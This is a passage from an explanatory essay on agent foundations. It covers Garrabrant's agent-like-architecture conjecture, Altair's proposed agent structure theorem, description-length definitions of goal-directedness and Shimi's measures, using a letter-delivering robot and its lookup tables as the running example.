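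Garrabrant wanted agent-like architecture to be general enough to include evolution. This risks making the conjecture almost empty, because if any information about the world counts as a world model and any process that reveals outcomes counts as a search, almost anything that reliably achieves a result must have both. But if only prediction counts, as in a planner, the wasp and the factory's robots are counterexamples. Garrabrant suggested that there may be degrees of agency, and that evolution alone can't produce much more than behaviour like the wasp's.

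Chance is harder still. Suppose someone fills in the 25-line table for room 25 by picking one of the four moves at random for each of the other 24 rooms. Eight of these rooms are in the same row or column as room 25, so only one move is right. In each of the other 16, two moves are equally good. The probability that every line is right is therefore

(1/4)⁸ × (1/2)¹⁶ = 1/2³²,

or about one in 4.3 billion. The calculation is the same for each of the 25 goal rooms, so a random 625-line table is right throughout with a probability of 1/2⁸⁰⁰, or less than one in 10²⁴⁰.

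If someone generated billions of random 25-line tables, tested them all and showed us one that worked, the testing would explain why we saw a working table. This is the reason for the last part of Garrabrant's conjecture. But if the first table happened to work, there would be no agent-like architecture anywhere to explain it. The conjecture can therefore hold only as a claim about what is likely, and Garrabrant suggested making it probabilistic.

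The lucky table would also deliver letters exactly as well as one written by a planner. Anyone who says that only the planner's table has a goal must think that two identical robots that always act the same way can have different goals because of how they were made. Garrabrant's clause doesn't imply this, because it concerns where well-chosen actions come from, and a planner can write a table's entries without the table having a goal of its own.

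### Altair's attempt to state a theorem

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair tried to turn the question into a claim that mathematicians could prove or disprove. Altair's working definition of an agent has three parts: a world model that learns from observations, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values used to choose among those results.

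At each step in the formal setting, the environment sends the policy an observation, the policy updates its memory and sends back an action, and the environment changes in response. We take a large class of policies and a large class of environments, run every policy in every environment for t steps, and score each policy on how well it does across all the environments. We keep only the policies whose score is close to the best possible and ask whether they have agent structure.

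The variety of environments matters because if they were all mazes without loops, the wall-following rule would get a perfect score, and Altair doesn't consider it an agent. Even with a wide enough variety, a giant table could still qualify, so Altair also limits the length of a policy's description. A table needs a line for every possible sequence of observations. With only two possible observations at each step, there are about a million sequences of 20 steps and a billion of 30, so a modest limit soon excludes the table.

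The hoped-for theorem would say that every remaining policy π satisfies

A(π) ≥ f(t, ε, ℓ),

where A measures agent structure from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent, ε is how far the policy falls short of the best possible score, and ℓ is the limit on its length. Ideally, f would approach 1 as the policies run for longer, the permitted shortfall shrinks and the length limit tightens. The limit must still leave room for at least one real agent, because no very short program does well in a complicated world. A function f that was always 0 would make the statement true but useless.

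Altair says this isn't even a conjecture yet, because most of its parts are undefined. In particular, nobody has said how to calculate A. Harwood's bound and Cross's result about finite automata answer small parts of the question by showing when a policy can't be a plain table. Altair would find a disproof equally exciting, such as a short policy that does well everywhere and has no agent structure.

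Altair also suggests excluding tables by adding environments until the tables have no lines for them. The same idea helps with some of the supposed counterexamples in the comments on Wentworth's post. One is a virus that makes a whole population cough, and another is a program that waits 24 hours and then takes over computers through a software flaw. Both have large effects without a world model. A commenter replied that the virus fails once people become immune and the program fails once someone fixes the flaw, whereas a planning agent could look for another way.

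A theorem of this kind would have no bearing on whether a giant table has a goal, since its assumptions exclude such tables. But for systems small enough to build, it would make the dispute between behavioural and structural definitions matter less, because a system that met one definition would usually meet the other.

### Do goals make policies short to describe?

Another proposal from 2020 defines goal-directedness by description length. We can describe a goal-directed policy by stating its goal and a general method for pursuing it. If the goal is to leave a maze, this description stays the same however large the maze is, whereas a list of moves gets longer with every square added.

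The proposal measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the policy. In a square grid of a million rooms, a table of moves takes two million bits. If its entries are random, almost certainly no much shorter program can produce it, since fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. But a short program can produce a table that leads to the south-east corner by the rule "south until the wall, then east".

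A table that copies a planner therefore counts as short, however much memory it uses, because the measure applies to the policy, not to how the robot stores it. A chess network may contain a billion numbers, but if a program of 50,000 bytes can train it from scratch, its complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes. The program's running time does not affect the measure. This proposal, like Shimi's view, therefore treats the complete table and the planner alike.

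A reader objected that a policy which always takes action A has an extremely short description but no goal. The proposal's author agreed, because such an agent does nothing to make sure it can still take action A if circumstances change. Another commenter suggested that a goal may have to concern something in the world beyond the agent's own output. The author doubted that this applied to every goal, but thought the distinction useful in this case. So a short description could be a sign of a goal, but it is not enough to establish one.

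The post robot shows that the counterexample depends on the surroundings. In the open building, a robot that always goes north reaches the north row from every room by the shortest route, as a planner with that goal would. If we put up a wall between the second and third rows with a gap in one column, the robot gets stuck if it starts south of the wall in any other column, while a planner heads for the gap. The robot that always goes north seems to have no goal because we can easily imagine it getting stuck at such a wall.

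Shimi later suggested measures that take this into account: how often the system reaches a possible goal across many environments, how quickly it does so compared with the best policy, and how well the goal explains its actions. Goals that random movement would reach easily score lower on the first measure, and a goal must be simpler to describe than the system, which rules out "do whatever this table does". The measures can also distinguish overlapping goals. If the 25-line table goes south first and then east, it reaches room 25 from all 25 rooms and passes through room 24 from 20 of them, so room 25 is the better candidate, but only by a small margin.

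### Which disagreements predict anything?

Shimi and a defender of the structural view make the same predictions about what a complete table will do. They disagree only about whether to say it has a goal. That choice of words could still matter to someone who thinks that goals deserve moral consideration, but observing the table's deliveries won't settle it.

Interfering with the machinery may affect the two robots differently. Deleting one line from the table affects one move, while deleting one line from the map can affect many routes. The searching robot may also take longer to choose a move when the route is complicated. Shimi's comparison covers how systems act in different environments, and it isn't obvious whether someone altering the machinery counts as part of the environment.

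The disagreement matters more in practice when we have seen only part of a system's behaviour, as is always the case with real systems. Suppose a robot has delivered letters correctly to rooms 1 to 20. If it searches a map, it should succeed with its first letter for room 21. If it uses a table that nobody filled in beyond room 20, it will fail. When we say that the robot has a planner inside, we are therefore making a prediction, which we can test by giving it a letter for a new room. A more realistic example is AlphaGo, which searches through possible continuations of a game of Go. One of its networks also plays very well without searching. It would be hard to tell the full program from the network by watching them play, but knowing which one is playing helps us predict its moves in positions we haven't seen.

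Knowing where a table came from can also help us predict whether the lines we haven't checked are right. Suppose we have checked 20 lines and all are right. If a planner wrote the table, the next line is almost certainly right too. If someone filled it in at random, the next line still has only a one in two or one in four chance of being right, depending on the room. Once we have checked every line, knowing the table's history no longer helps us predict what the robot will do in that building.

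The history becomes relevant again if whoever wrote the table is still there and can write a new one when the goal changes.
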